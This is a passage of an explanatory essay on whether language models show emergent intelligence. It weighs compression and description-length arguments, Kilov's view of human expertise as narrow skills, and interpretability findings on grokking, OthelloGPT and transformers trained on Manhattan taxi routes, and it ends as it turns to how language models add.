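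Neither result shows intelligence in the sense of Krakauer and colleagues. Huang and colleagues use "intelligence" to mean average benchmark scores, which measure ability at tasks, not how the network achieves it. The correlation also weakened considerably when the text did not match the test, such as when they compared compression of ordinary web pages with mathematics scores. If compression measured one general quality, the choice of text should matter less. Huang and colleagues also left out models further trained as assistants, the kind most people use, because these no longer predict arbitrary text well.

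### From lower loss to understanding

Supporters of the compression argument explain the correlation by what a network must learn to keep lowering its loss. It can first learn simple regularities, such as common words, frequent word pairs and grammar. After that, most of the loss it can still avoid is on tokens that depend on what the text describes, such as the answer to a sum or the next move in a chess game. To predict those tokens, it needs a model of arithmetic or chess. Xuyang and colleagues write that effective compression "relies upon identifying latent regularities and structural features within data", and call this process fundamental to intelligence. Delétang and colleagues write that "a model that compresses well generalizes well".

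For example, no network can store every sum of two ten-digit numbers in a table, because there are too many. If a network can only guess, its loss is about 3.3 bits per digit, or 33 bits for ten digits. To bring that loss near zero, it has to find a method shorter than the table.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason based on a predictor's limited computing power. Its example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which small patterns such as "gliders" travel across the grid and collide. A predictor with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell and would never need the concept of a glider. When computing power is limited, the predictor does better to learn the kinds of objects and how they behave. Those objects are a coarse-graining, and the rules for them are an effective theory. On this argument, limited computing power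 pushes a network towards the kind of internal summary that Krakauer and colleagues require.

Finzi and colleagues also tested the idea on records of chess games. They trained some networks on the moves followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. The second order is harder to learn because the network must work out the moves from the position, whereas getting the position from the moves is simple bookkeeping. With little computing power, the two orders gave similar results, probably because the networks learned only surface statistics. With more computing power, the networks given the harder task learned more structure. Finzi and colleagues write that this task forces the model "to develop richer board-state representations".

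This is a very clear form of the supporters' inference, but the evidence is indirect. Finzi and colleagues estimated the amount of structure from training results, and the board representations are their interpretation. The networks also ended with a higher loss on the harder task, so a lower loss on one body of text than on another does not indicate more understanding.

The inference from lower loss to understanding has two further problems. First, understanding any one subject can lower the loss very little. Suppose a ten-digit sum appears once in every million tokens, and the average loss is 3 bits per token. Learning to add would then remove 33 bits out of 3 million, or about 0.001 percent, and a network might remove more by memorising names and dates. Second, a bag of heuristics could also lower the loss substantially. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two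 numbers, so a list of 100 cases is enough to predict it. Other narrow rules could estimate the first digit, and each would lower the loss somewhat.

### Counting the weights

The most important objection is that a short encoding of the data is not the same as a small model. Nobody can decompress Chinchilla's version of Wikipedia without a copy of Chinchilla. An honest total therefore includes the model's weights, the numbers that make up nearly all of its parameters. Statisticians call this total a two-part code:

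total length = bits to describe the model + bits to encode the data with the model's help.

Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one with the smallest total of its own description length and the length of the data encoded with it. A more complicated model is better only if it saves more bits on the data than its longer description adds. Delétang and colleagues calculated this total for a gigabyte of Wikipedia, counting two bytes for each model parameter.

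| Compressor | Size without the weights | Size with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2, used by the 7zip program | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Network with 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3% | 14,008.3% |

Counting its weights, Chinchilla's compressed version of Wikipedia is 140 times the size of the original. The small network is the best of the five by this measure. Delétang and colleagues found that, for any fixed amount of text, adding parameters beyond a certain model size increased the combined size of the weights and the compressed text.

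One reply is that the weights only need to be counted once, and Huang and colleagues treat their size as negligible over enough text. Chinchilla saves 14.7 percentage points compared with LZMA2. At that rate, the savings would exceed its 140 gigabytes of weights after about 950 gigabytes of text, which is little compared with the internet. This accounting is fair, but it doesn't show that the model is compact. A table of 810,000 three-digit sums isn't compact, yet it would also save more space than it takes up if the text contained enough sums.

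### Charging for the model as it learns

A better reply is that the size of the weights greatly overstates how much a network has learned. A network with random weights takes up as much space as a trained one, yet a short program can generate it. Prequential (predictive sequential) coding avoids sending the weights. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same training program. The sender encodes the first token using the untrained network's probabilities, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their networks on that token, which keeps the two copies identical, and move on to the next. By the end, the receiver has the text and the trained network.

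The early tokens take more bits to encode because the network predicts them badly, and those extra bits are counted as the description length of the model. Suppose tokens take an average of 8 bits each during the first million, 5 during the second and 4 during the third, and the final network would need 4 bits for any of them. The whole transmission takes 17 million bits. With the final network already in place, it would take 12 million. The difference of 5 million bits is an estimate of how much information the network absorbed. On a graph of loss against training data, it is the area between the curve and the final loss.

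In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier used the method to send the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits. The message took 4,100 bits, about 2 percent of its uncompressed length, and left the receiver with a network that classified 99.5 percent of new digits correctly. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), one of the two leading programs on the Large Text Compression Benchmark also uses the method, with a neural network that trains on the text while compressing it. Delétang and colleagues did not try the method with their large models, because both sender and receiver would have to repeat the training.

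Under this accounting, a network with more parameters can have a shorter total code, because larger models often need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. This answers the simplest form of the objection, that a model with a huge number of parameters has compressed nothing.

It is less certain how accurately the extra bits measure the model, because strictly every bit of the message encodes data and none describes the weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, given the training method, the description length of the trained weights is at most the average number of extra bits. The proof assumes that the network fits its training data almost perfectly, which language models rarely do, and the experiments used image classifiers. Finzi and colleagues use the area under the loss curve as a rough estimate but say that it is not rigorous. A stricter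 method, in which a second network learns from text that the first one generates, gave them values that were usually several times smaller.

Prequential coding gives some information about internal structure, because it scores each token before the network trains on it. In the example of three-digit sums, suppose that encoding a guessed answer takes about 10 bits. A network that can only memorise has to guess the answer to each of the 810,000 pairs once, which takes about 8.1 million bits. A network that finds the carrying rule after 10,000 sums needs about 100,000 bits for those sums and almost none for later ones. A short prequential code therefore rules out a plain table of past cases when most cases are new.

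The method measures how much a network has absorbed, not whether the network stores it as a few reusable variables or as many separate rules, so it does not rule out a bag of heuristics. A network that learned a few hundred narrow rules after 20,000 sums would have a code only twice as long as that of the network with the carrying rule. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which measures learning in a closely related way, specifies that the information it counts is "not semantic or representation-level information". Finzi and colleagues also warn that more structure does not guarantee success on any particular unfamiliar task.

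Their results also make it less clear that better predictors are compact. They expect the best model's description to grow longer with more data and computing power, because there is more structure to find. A better predictor would then contain more ideas in total, even if each one covers many cases. A falling loss therefore cannot show whether a network is doing "more with less" in the sense of Krakauer and colleagues.

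Researchers can measure compression more directly by looking inside the network. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) treats training as lossy compression, in which a network discards information that does not help it predict. Models first expanded their internal representations and then slowly compressed them, although models with fewer than 7 billion parameters struggled to compress them. Across six families of models, those closer to the theoretical optimum for compression did better on six benchmarks. Krakauer and colleagues allow that an effective predictor might count as having a world model if researchers can show that it uses a minimum of information, and these measurements are closer to that kind of evidence than the size of a compressed file is. But their compression condition also requires evidence that the network computes its answers from the summary, which a correlation between compression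 and benchmark scores cannot provide.

### Emergence without compression

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík concludes that language models have emergent abilities, but his argument doesn't use compression. He starts from the fact that an artificial neuron does something very simple: it adds up its inputs, giving each a different weight, and passes the result through a fixed function. The function is nonlinear, meaning that its output is not simply proportional to its input. This nonlinearity lets the whole network do things that no single neuron can, and nobody can predict what those things will be by studying the neurons one at a time. Without it, many layers of neurons could do no more than one layer can.

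Havlík compares this to what the philosopher Mark Bedau calls weak emergence, or "underivability except by simulation", which means that the only way to find out what a system will do is to run it. Neural networks are also extremely sensitive to their initial weights. Havlík cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen (2021) in which changing a single initial weight by about one part in ten billion could affect the outcome as much as choosing them all afresh. On this view, larger networks have more room for emergent abilities, but these also depend on design, data and training. Havlík rejects the idea that in-context learning explains these abilities away, because a prompt is only a pattern of inputs, and the response to it still comes from the network as a whole.

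Like Krakauer and colleagues, Havlík looks for emergence inside the network rather than in a graph of scores, but sets a much weaker requirement. A table of sums spread across millions of weights would meet it if nobody could derive the network's behaviour from its separate neurons. Under the compression argument, the same table would show that the network had not learned the rule for addition.

The two arguments also treat shortcuts in opposite ways. For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence makes a system easier to predict, because a few summary variables can replace the details. Bedau's criterion is the lack of a shortcut from the details to the outcome. An experiment by Finzi and colleagues illustrates the difference. They trained language models to predict simple cellular automata 48 steps ahead. Under rule 54, the models kept improving with more training, because the patterns were complex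 but partly regular. Under rule 30, they made no progress, because the outcome looks random to any predictor with limited computing power. Rule 30 fits Bedau's description well, since running it seems to be the only practical way to learn the result. But the models found no summary of it that they could use for prediction, so it does not meet Krakauer and colleagues' stricter standard.

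## The case that human intelligence is also an accumulation of special skills

Supporters of the compression argument think language models may meet the standard for intelligence set by Krakauer and colleagues, but Kilov, a researcher at the Australian National University, doubts that even people meet it. Writing in March 2026, he accepts the distinction between emergent capabilities and emergent intelligence, and calls it a clear yardstick for progress. He also agrees that current language models resemble a vast collection of specialised patterns, but argues that most human thinking does too. He thinks people usually solve new problems by adding to their specialised knowledge, not by extending a few general ideas.

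### The general and the tumour

Kilov starts with experiments on analogy. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a patient with an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their effects add up only where they meet.

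Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force but not under a small one, so he splits his army into small groups, which take different roads and reach the fortress at the same time.

| What the students had read | Hint to use it? | Found the converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (individual sessions) | – | 0 of 10 |
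| The fortress story (individual sessions) | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| Nothing (written test) | – | 8% of 50 |
| The fortress story (written test) | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| The fortress story and two unrelated stories, from memory | Yes | 11 of 12 |
| The same three stories, from memory | No | 3 of 15 |
| The fortress story alone, from memory | No | 7 of 17 |

The highest scores are slightly too high. In the individual sessions, the experimenter reminded stuck students to use the story, and the 76 percent includes partial solutions. The 3 of 15 may also be too high, because two of those three students gave only partial solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories. Students with and without the hint remembered the fortress story about equally well, so forgetting does not explain the low score. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*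 and found that people without a hint did no better than people who had never read the story.

So people often miss a useful analogy, but most can use it after a hint. In the three-story experiment, students were told only that one of the stories might help, not which one or how. To get from soldiers to rays, a student had to discard nearly everything in the story and keep a summary such as "split the force and let the parts meet at the target". Separate skills for military and medical problems would not explain how students reused this coarse-graining, with small changes, in a field that the story never mentioned.

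Another result suggests that students were doing more than copying the general's solution, because the story helped more when its problem better matched the one they had to solve. Gick and Holyoak wrote a version that describes the general splitting his army in almost the same words, but he does it to stage a parade that the whole country can see. With a hint, only 49 percent of its readers found the converging rays, compared with 76 percent of those who read about the attack.

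Krakauer and colleagues regard low-effort verbal instruction as a sign of human intelligence, and one sentence that raises success from 20 to 92 percent is a good example. Kilov can fairly reply that noticing the analogy is the harder part. A student with three stories in mind can check each in turn, but in ordinary life almost any memory might contain the useful analogy, as Gick and Holyoak point out. They also warn against generalising from a single puzzle. Some later evidence is more favourable to unprompted transfer. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people used analogous cues without a hint when they came across the cues after failing to solve a problem. Gick and Holyoak had tried a similar order with the fortress story and found no benefit.

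### Gardens and marching bands

Kilov's second example concerns what happens after someone notices an analogy. In *Mathematical Problem Solving by Analogy*, Novick and Holyoak (1991) taught students to work out how many plants a couple bought for their garden. The number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 10, 4 or 5, and no remainder when divided by 6. The quick method starts with the lowest common multiple of 10, 4 and 5, which is 20. Adding 2 to each multiple of 20 gives 22, 42, 62 and so on, and 42 is the first of these divisible by 6.

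The students then had to find the size of a marching band with between 45 and 200 members. Rows of 12, 8 or 3 leave one person over, and rows of 5 leave nobody over. The lowest common multiple of 12, 8 and 3 is now 24, and adding 1 to its multiples gives 25, 49, 73, 97, 121 and 145. The answer is 145, the only one of these numbers that is above 45 and divisible by 5.

Without a hint, 19 percent of the students fully applied the garden method to the band problem. Of those told to use the garden problem, 35 percent did, as did 50 percent of those told which numbers corresponded. In a second experiment, other students had less time and tried two problems, the band problem and a similar one about cookies. Of those told which numbers corresponded, 68 percent used the method successfully at least once. Kilov combines these last two figures when he writes that only 50 to 68 percent succeeded.

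They measure use of the taught method, not correct answers. In the first experiment, about 60 percent of students solved the band problem whichever hint they had, though some used slower methods. Among the students who knew the corresponding numbers, a further 40 percent applied part of the method, so nine in ten used at least some of it. Typical mistakes were to stop after finding 24, or to keep doubling it to get 24, 48 and 96. Novick and Holyoak conclude that adapting a method is a separate difficulty from seeing which parts of two problems correspond.

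Kilov takes this as evidence that using an analogy requires knowledge of the particular subject. Novick and Holyoak's second experiment supports him, since scores on a standard mathematics exam predicted who would transfer the method, while scores on a general test of verbal analogies did not.

But mathematical knowledge is broader than a list of solved cases. The same few ideas about multiples and remainders apply to plants and musicians, and the students needed only one worked example to learn how to combine them. Novick and Holyoak also asked the students to describe what the two solutions had in common, then gave them a harder problem about seashells with no hint. Of those who had described the method well, 77 percent used it at least partly, compared with 20 percent of those who had described it badly. The link held after the researchers controlled for how well each student had applied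 the method to the band. We would expect this if a general summary helps people apply a method to a new problem.

Transfer between subjects can also be common under the right conditions. Novick and Holyoak describe an experiment by Bassok and Holyoak (1989) in which students learned formulas for algebra problems and then tried physics problems with the same structure. Of the trained students, 72 percent used the algebra formulas, while none of the untrained students did. Bassok and Holyoak also report earlier findings that several examples with different content help people see the structure they share. Transfer after a single story may therefore be low partly because the students had little to compare.

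### Experts outside their specialty

College students may be a poor test of an account of intelligence modeled on mathematicians and physicists, so Kilov turns to experts and argues that their skills are surprisingly narrow. He cites a study by Chase and Simon (1973), in which chess experts remembered positions from real games far better than weaker players did, but lost most of that advantage when the pieces were placed at random. In a study by Nodine and Krupinski (1998), radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in *Where's Waldo?* pictures.

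Neither result is good evidence against compact internal models. A random chess position has almost no regularities, so no summary can shorten it. Expert players would lose their advantage on random boards whether they relied on a few deep ideas about chess or on thousands of memorised patterns. The *Where's Waldo?* test has a similar flaw. An idea can carry over only between problems with the same form, and an X-ray and a crowded cartoon have little in common beyond containing something hard to find.

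Kilov has better evidence from tasks that changed only slightly. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to arbitrary new rules, and expert accountants struggled more than novices to apply a tax law that replaced an old one. In one set of chess puzzles, a single idea solved the first four. Experts reused it on the fifth and overlooked a better solution that weaker players found. These experts seem to have used a stored routine when they should have thought again. They may also have had a general understanding but tried the routine first because it was quicker. Kilov does not say whether the bridge experts still outplayed the novices after the rules changed.

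The surgical evidence is mixed. Kilov cites a 2007 study in which only previous use of a virtual-reality simulator predicted surgeons' scores on it; years of practice and the number of keyhole operations performed did not. *Resident Endoscopy Experience Correlates Poorly with Performance on a Virtual Reality Simulator* (2022) reports a similar pattern among trainee doctors, although the more experienced trainees differed on two measures of speed and efficiency in a difficult simulated case.

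Kilov also cites *Randomized controlled trial of virtual reality simulator training* (Park, MacRae and colleagues, 2007) as evidence that simulator scores poorly predict performance on patients. The participants were 24 trainees with limited experience, so the trial provides little evidence about experts. *The role of simulation in the development of technical competence*, a review of surgical training, lists two other randomised trials, with 16 and 20 trainees, in which practice on a simulator did improve performance in real operations. If practice on a simulator helps in real operations but experience of real operations does not raise simulator scores, the simulator may be a poor measure of surgical skill.

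One could object that surgery depends more on trained hands than on reasoning. Kilov replies that John Krakauer himself, in a 2013 paper with the philosopher Jason Stanley, denied that there is a sharp line between practical skill and factual knowledge.

Kilov's own explanation of why expertise is narrow raises a stronger objection. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could beat an ordinary player with any opening, but only a few openings are good enough against an equal. As competition gets harder, fewer responses work and skills become more specialised, much as a corkscrew opens wine better than a pocketknife but does little else. If so, skills should be narrowest at the top of demanding fields with fixed tasks. Chess and surgery would then be unusual examples, and we couldn't infer from them how people handle unfamiliar problems in general.

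Experts also sort problems differently from novices. They tend to group problems by deep structure, a finding that is well documented according to *Role of Analogical Reasoning in the Induction of Problem Categories*. An expert who relied on a store of separate routines would not need such categories, but could form them after seeing enough cases.

### Rare ideas that spread

Kilov concedes that some experts carry ideas between fields, and calls the inverse square law a real instance of emergent intelligence. But he thinks such cases are rare and that luck may explain many of them. He cites a theory of creativity in which people produce many partly blind guesses and keep the few that work. In support, he cites a finding that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between.

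He illustrates this with coin tosses. If 10,000 people each toss a fair coin 20 times, about 200 will get at least 15 heads, and an observer who saw only those people might credit them with a special technique. (Kilov gives the number as about ten, which is roughly right for 17 heads.) But even if luck determines which guesses succeed, it doesn't explain where the guesses come from. A scientist might try ten analogies and find that one works, but each attempt would still involve fitting an old idea to a new problem.

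Rarity also matters less than Kilov suggests, because people talk to each other. If each person has a 1 in 15 chance of noticing an analogy, independently of everyone else, the chance that at least one person in a group of 50 notices it is 1 − (14/15)⁵⁰, or about 97 percent. That person can then give the others the hint. Most people who use the inverse square law were taught it, and they can apply it to sound, light or gravity after a few lessons. A civilisation can therefore rely heavily on transfer even if its members rarely transfer ideas unprompted.

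### An archipelago of experts

Kilov concludes that artificial general intelligence might be "an archipelago of experts", a system of perhaps millions of specialised modules. One might diagnose eye diseases, another plan supply chains and another read legal documents, and they would share no ideas. He argues that we call chess champions and surgeons intelligent, although on his account their skill consists mostly of separate patterns, so to be consistent we should also call a machine built that way intelligent. If he is right, the accumulation of narrow abilities in current models could already be a path to general intelligence.

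Even if human expertise is as narrow as Kilov thinks, this argument has two gaps. The first is that something has to decide which expert should handle a new problem. The students who knew the fortress story but could not solve the tumour puzzle had the right expert available and did not use it. This choice becomes harder as the number of experts grows.

The other gap is that people keep acquiring new skills, often from little data. Novick and Holyoak's students learned a new method from one example. If human skills were entirely separate, people would have to learn each one from scratch, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn so many in one lifetime. Either the skills share ideas, as Krakauer and colleagues would say, or people have a very good general method for learning new ones, and a fixed set of separate skills would have neither.

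In *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* (2025), the Google executives Agüera y Arcas and Manyika compared regions of the brain's cortex to human experts who have each learned a particular field. On their account, every region starts with the same general learning algorithm and then specialises. One region specialises in reading, a skill too recent for evolution to have produced a dedicated organ for it. Their account fits Kilov's claim that mature skills are specialised, but it explains the variety of those skills by a shared learning algorithm.

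### Judging intelligence by what it achieves

Kilov's conclusion is close to the broader view that intelligence is whatever a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika defend much of this view. They point out that we use the word "wings" for both birds and planes because both kinds serve for flight, although they work differently, and they think the same should apply to intelligence. They also argue that individual humans are now less general than large language models, because no single person has a comparable breadth of skills.

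In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, Agüera y Arcas (2025) bases this on Alan Turing's proof that very different machines can carry out the same computation. He rejects the claim that brains compute the right way and current AI the wrong way. He argues that if intelligence is a function, a perfect imitation of it is real intelligence.

But he does not hold the view in its purest form. He and Manyika also say that intelligence involves predicting the future from past experience, which is a claim about how it works. In the Long Now essay, he argues that an animal that picks only the fruit in a forest must have learned to model what fruit looks like. He treats good performance as proof of an internal model rather than a substitute for one. That brings him closer to supporters of the compression argument than to Kilov, who is willing to do without unifying models.

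In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Anyone who judges intelligence purely by the range of problems solved would have to call Blockhead intelligent, but Krakauer and colleagues would not, however large its database, because it never uses one idea to answer two questions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that language models are not literally like Blockhead, because they produce text that is not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

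Kilov's archipelago is less extreme, since its modules recognise patterns instead of looking up whole conversations, but it raises the same issue. Suppose two systems solve the same problems, one by adapting a few ideas and the other by using a separate specialised module for each kind of problem. Krakauer and colleagues would call only the first intelligent, while Kilov would call both intelligent. Both sides could agree on how the two systems work and still disagree about whether "intelligence" means a way of solving problems or the range of problems solved.

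## Do trained networks contain compact models or many special rules?

Kilov, like Krakauer and colleagues, thinks language models are collections of specialised patterns. Researchers can check this using mechanistic interpretability, which involves working out which parts of a trained network produce a particular behaviour and what those parts compute.

Krakauer and colleagues ask for coarse-grained variables inside the network that explain a behaviour and screen off the weights and activations beneath them. (Activations are the numbers a network calculates while processing a particular input.) To prove that such variables exist, researchers would have to show that they can read a small set of them from the activations, that altering one changes the output as the proposed rules predict, and that once the variables are known, the remaining activity does not help predict the output.

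Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and researchers suspect that one internal variable records whether to carry. They run the network on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and copy that variable's value into the network while it works on 11 + 12. If they are right, the answer should change from 23 to 33. They can then repeat the test with values copied from 38 + 44 and other sums that need a carry. If the answer is 33 every time, the carry is the only detail of those sums that affects it.

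Reading out a variable is the easiest part and the least convincing. Researchers usually train a probe, a small separate program, to predict the variable from the network's activations. Millière and Buckner warn that a successful probe shows only a correlation, since activations can contain information that the network never uses. A complicated probe might even do the calculation itself.

### Addition on a clock

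The best-understood case is a tiny network that adds numbers modulo 113, like hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which wraps round to 37. A complete table of answers would cover 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind most language models, on 30 percent of these pairs and tested it on the rest.

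The network turns each number into an angle, as if marking it on a clock face. It stores the angle as a sine and a cosine, then combines the two numbers with the standard formulas for adding angles, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score, roughly the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over several values of w. Each w equals 2πk/113 for some whole number k. When c is the correct answer, every angle is a whole number of turns, where cosine is largest, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

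One clock would be enough in principle, but with k = 1 the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, too close to distinguish reliably. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a faster clock separates neighbours better but gives numbers elsewhere on the dial nearly the same score as the correct answer. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five clocks, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

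Five clocks need ten summary variables, a sine and a cosine for each. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything else from the signal that passes from the neurons to the output, the loss fell by half, so the discarded detail was slightly harmful. When they removed only the ten variables, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. This is about as close to screening off as anyone could expect in a trained network. However, most of their tests removed or replaced parts of the network. A stricter test would turn the stored angles by one mark and check that every answer rises by one.

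The network uses few variables but has many parameters. Its layer sizes give a total of about 226,000 weights, nearly 18 times the number of entries in the table. That leaves plenty of room to memorise every entry, so the parameter count alone doesn't show that the network uses a short method instead.

### Before the jump in the score

At first the network memorised its training pairs. It soon answered all of them correctly but failed on nearly all other pairs. Its accuracy on those other pairs jumped to almost 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

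Nanda and colleagues used the five clocks to follow what happened in between, deleting the clocks' contribution to the output at each stage of training and measuring how much worse the network did on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 epochs, deletion did no harm, because the network was relying on memorised answers. From then until about epoch 9,400, deletion did increasing harm, although the intact network's scores on both training and unseen pairs hardly changed. The network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the clocks. The score on unseen pairs jumped only in the next phase, when the network dropped the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that these answers had been noise that drowned out the general method.

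The test score therefore jumped thousands of epochs after the new structure began to form, and the structure itself grew smoothly. Test scores alone would have made the change look later and more abrupt than it was. Even though Nanda and colleagues understood the full mechanism, they could not predict when the jump would come.

Longer training caused the change, together with weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks every weight and so favours solutions that need less total weight. The network and its training set stayed the same size throughout, so scale was not the cause. The change never happened without weight decay or a similar pressure. With enough training pairs, the delay disappeared.

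The task seems to affect what a network learns as much as the training does. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same periodic variables and trigonometric formulas in a diffusion model, a network that generates images, after it learned modular addition from pictures of numbers. But networks can solve the same task in different ways. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues (2023) found networks that use a different method, called "pizza", and some that run several methods side by side. The network's design also matters, and *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes designs suited to circular arithmetic that reach the general solution sooner.

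### OthelloGPT's board

OthelloGPT has a harder task, predicting legal moves in the board game Othello. Two players place pieces on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if it traps a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and one of the player's own. The trapped pieces then change colour. Li and colleagues (2023) trained the network, which has eight layers and 25 million parameters, on lists of random legal moves and never showed it a board or the rules. More than 99 percent of its predicted moves are legal.

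*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the search for the network's internal board. Simple probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong more than 20 percent of the time about whether a square was black, white or empty. More complex probes had error rates as low as 1.7 percent, but they might have computed the board themselves instead of reading it from the network. A later group led by Nanda found that the results differed because the network records pieces as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. Simple probes for "mine" and "yours" were more than 99 percent accurate from the middle layers onwards.

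Researchers also edited the network's internal representation of the board. When they flipped a piece in the activations, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, repeated this with simple edits that worked almost every time. Given these results, Krakauer and colleagues' doubts about the board's role in the predictions seem too cautious.

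The board is also a coarse-graining of the move history. Many sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and once a player knows the position and whose turn it is, the earlier moves don't affect which moves are legal. This reduces a list of up to 60 moves to 64 squares with three possible values each.

A network doesn't need to be large to represent the Othello board. Hazineh and colleagues (2023) found a representation of it in a single-layer network, though deeper networks represented it more strongly. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found board layouts in seven language models that they trained on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. The models learned very similar features. Because the board representation appears across so many sizes and designs, the task explains it better than scale does.

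### The bag of heuristics

A network that represents the board compactly may still compute it with many separate rules. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied how the network works out the board and then the legal moves, and found many narrow rules, each tied to a few squares. One rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it. Lin and colleagues thought it most likely that the network has only such rules, but they could not exclude the possibility that it also uses a single short method.

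They counted 1,036 board patterns that can make a move legal, and found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns permitting one particular move. One sentence of the game's rules generates all 1,036 patterns, even though they look like a long list of special cases. There is one pattern for each combination of a square, a direction and a length of trapped line that fits on the board, with 672 along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals.

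Readers of the post argued that a transformer may have no better option than many special rules. A program with loops can check the squares one after another using the same few instructions, but a network that checks them all at once needs a separate detector for each place, and together these look like many unrelated rules. The network also cannot update its board move by move, because it cannot feed a finished board back into its earlier layers, and it has only eight layers to process up to 60 moves.

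So the rules may be a short algorithm written out case by case. Even then, the network does not reuse the algorithm in the way Krakauer and colleagues have in mind. A person who knows how to trap a line of pieces can immediately play on a 10 × 10 board, but neurons tied to particular squares of an 8 × 8 board would be of no use on the added squares.

Later work supports a mixed picture. Singh and colleagues tried to describe each neuron with a short decision tree, a chain of at most four questions about the board. In the layer where this worked best, the trees described 913 of 2,048 neurons well. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern, such as a particular diagonal, and looked at moves to squares away from the centre. The probability of the move fell to less than a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 percent of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.8 percent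 of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons evidently do what the trees describe, but in most positions the network could find the move without them.

Some of the remaining activity may be more systematic. Singh and colleagues mention that Maar (2025) identified circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not fit the decision-tree description. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes rules with a common form, each specifying a square, a direction and a number of pieces to flip. Nobody has shown whether the network has a shared mechanism behind these rules or learned each one separately. The evidence does support a compact representation of the board in the middle of the calculation, with many local rules before and after it.

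### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), tested for compact models using only the network's behaviour. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models gave legal turns almost every time and usually found a valid route. Applied to behaviour, the screening-off condition means that a model with a map should allow the same continuations after any two journeys that reach the same junction with the same destination, whatever streets they took.

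The models often failed this test. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the models' predictions, it contained streets that do not exist, some with physically impossible directions. The errors also affected navigation. Forcing a detour at just 1 percent of turns cut one model's success rate from nearly 100 percent to about two-thirds. A model trained on random journeys handled detours better than models trained on efficient ones, probably because its training data included more of the unusual situations that detours create.

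They found the same contrast in Othello. A version of OthelloGPT trained on random games did well on their tests, while one trained on championship games did badly, although both nearly always predicted legal moves. Good players reach only a small, unrepresentative share of the possible positions, so narrow rules cover more of the positions in their games. This is strong evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee a coherent model, and that the variety of the training data helps determine whether one forms.

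A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), used the example that Krakauer and colleagues chose to illustrate intelligence. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets, and it learned to accurately predict their future positions. They then trained it a little further to report the force on each planet, and ran an automatic search for a formula that fitted the reported forces. Instead of the inverse square law, the search returned nonsensical formulas that differed between samples of solar systems.

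The network may still have had a compact model. Kepler could predict orbits from ellipses without knowing about forces, and a network trained only on positions might also have found a summary that leaves out forces. But the experiment shows that the network had not found Newton's summary, which, unlike Kepler's, also applies to falling apples and tides. In Othello, the same method suggested that networks tend to treat two boards alike if they allow the same next moves, so the networks may keep mainly the details of the board that their training task requires.

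### How language models add

Arithmetic is the best place to look for similar structure in ordinary language models, because researchers know what a correct method would be. Two studies appear to disagree about how the models do arithmetic.

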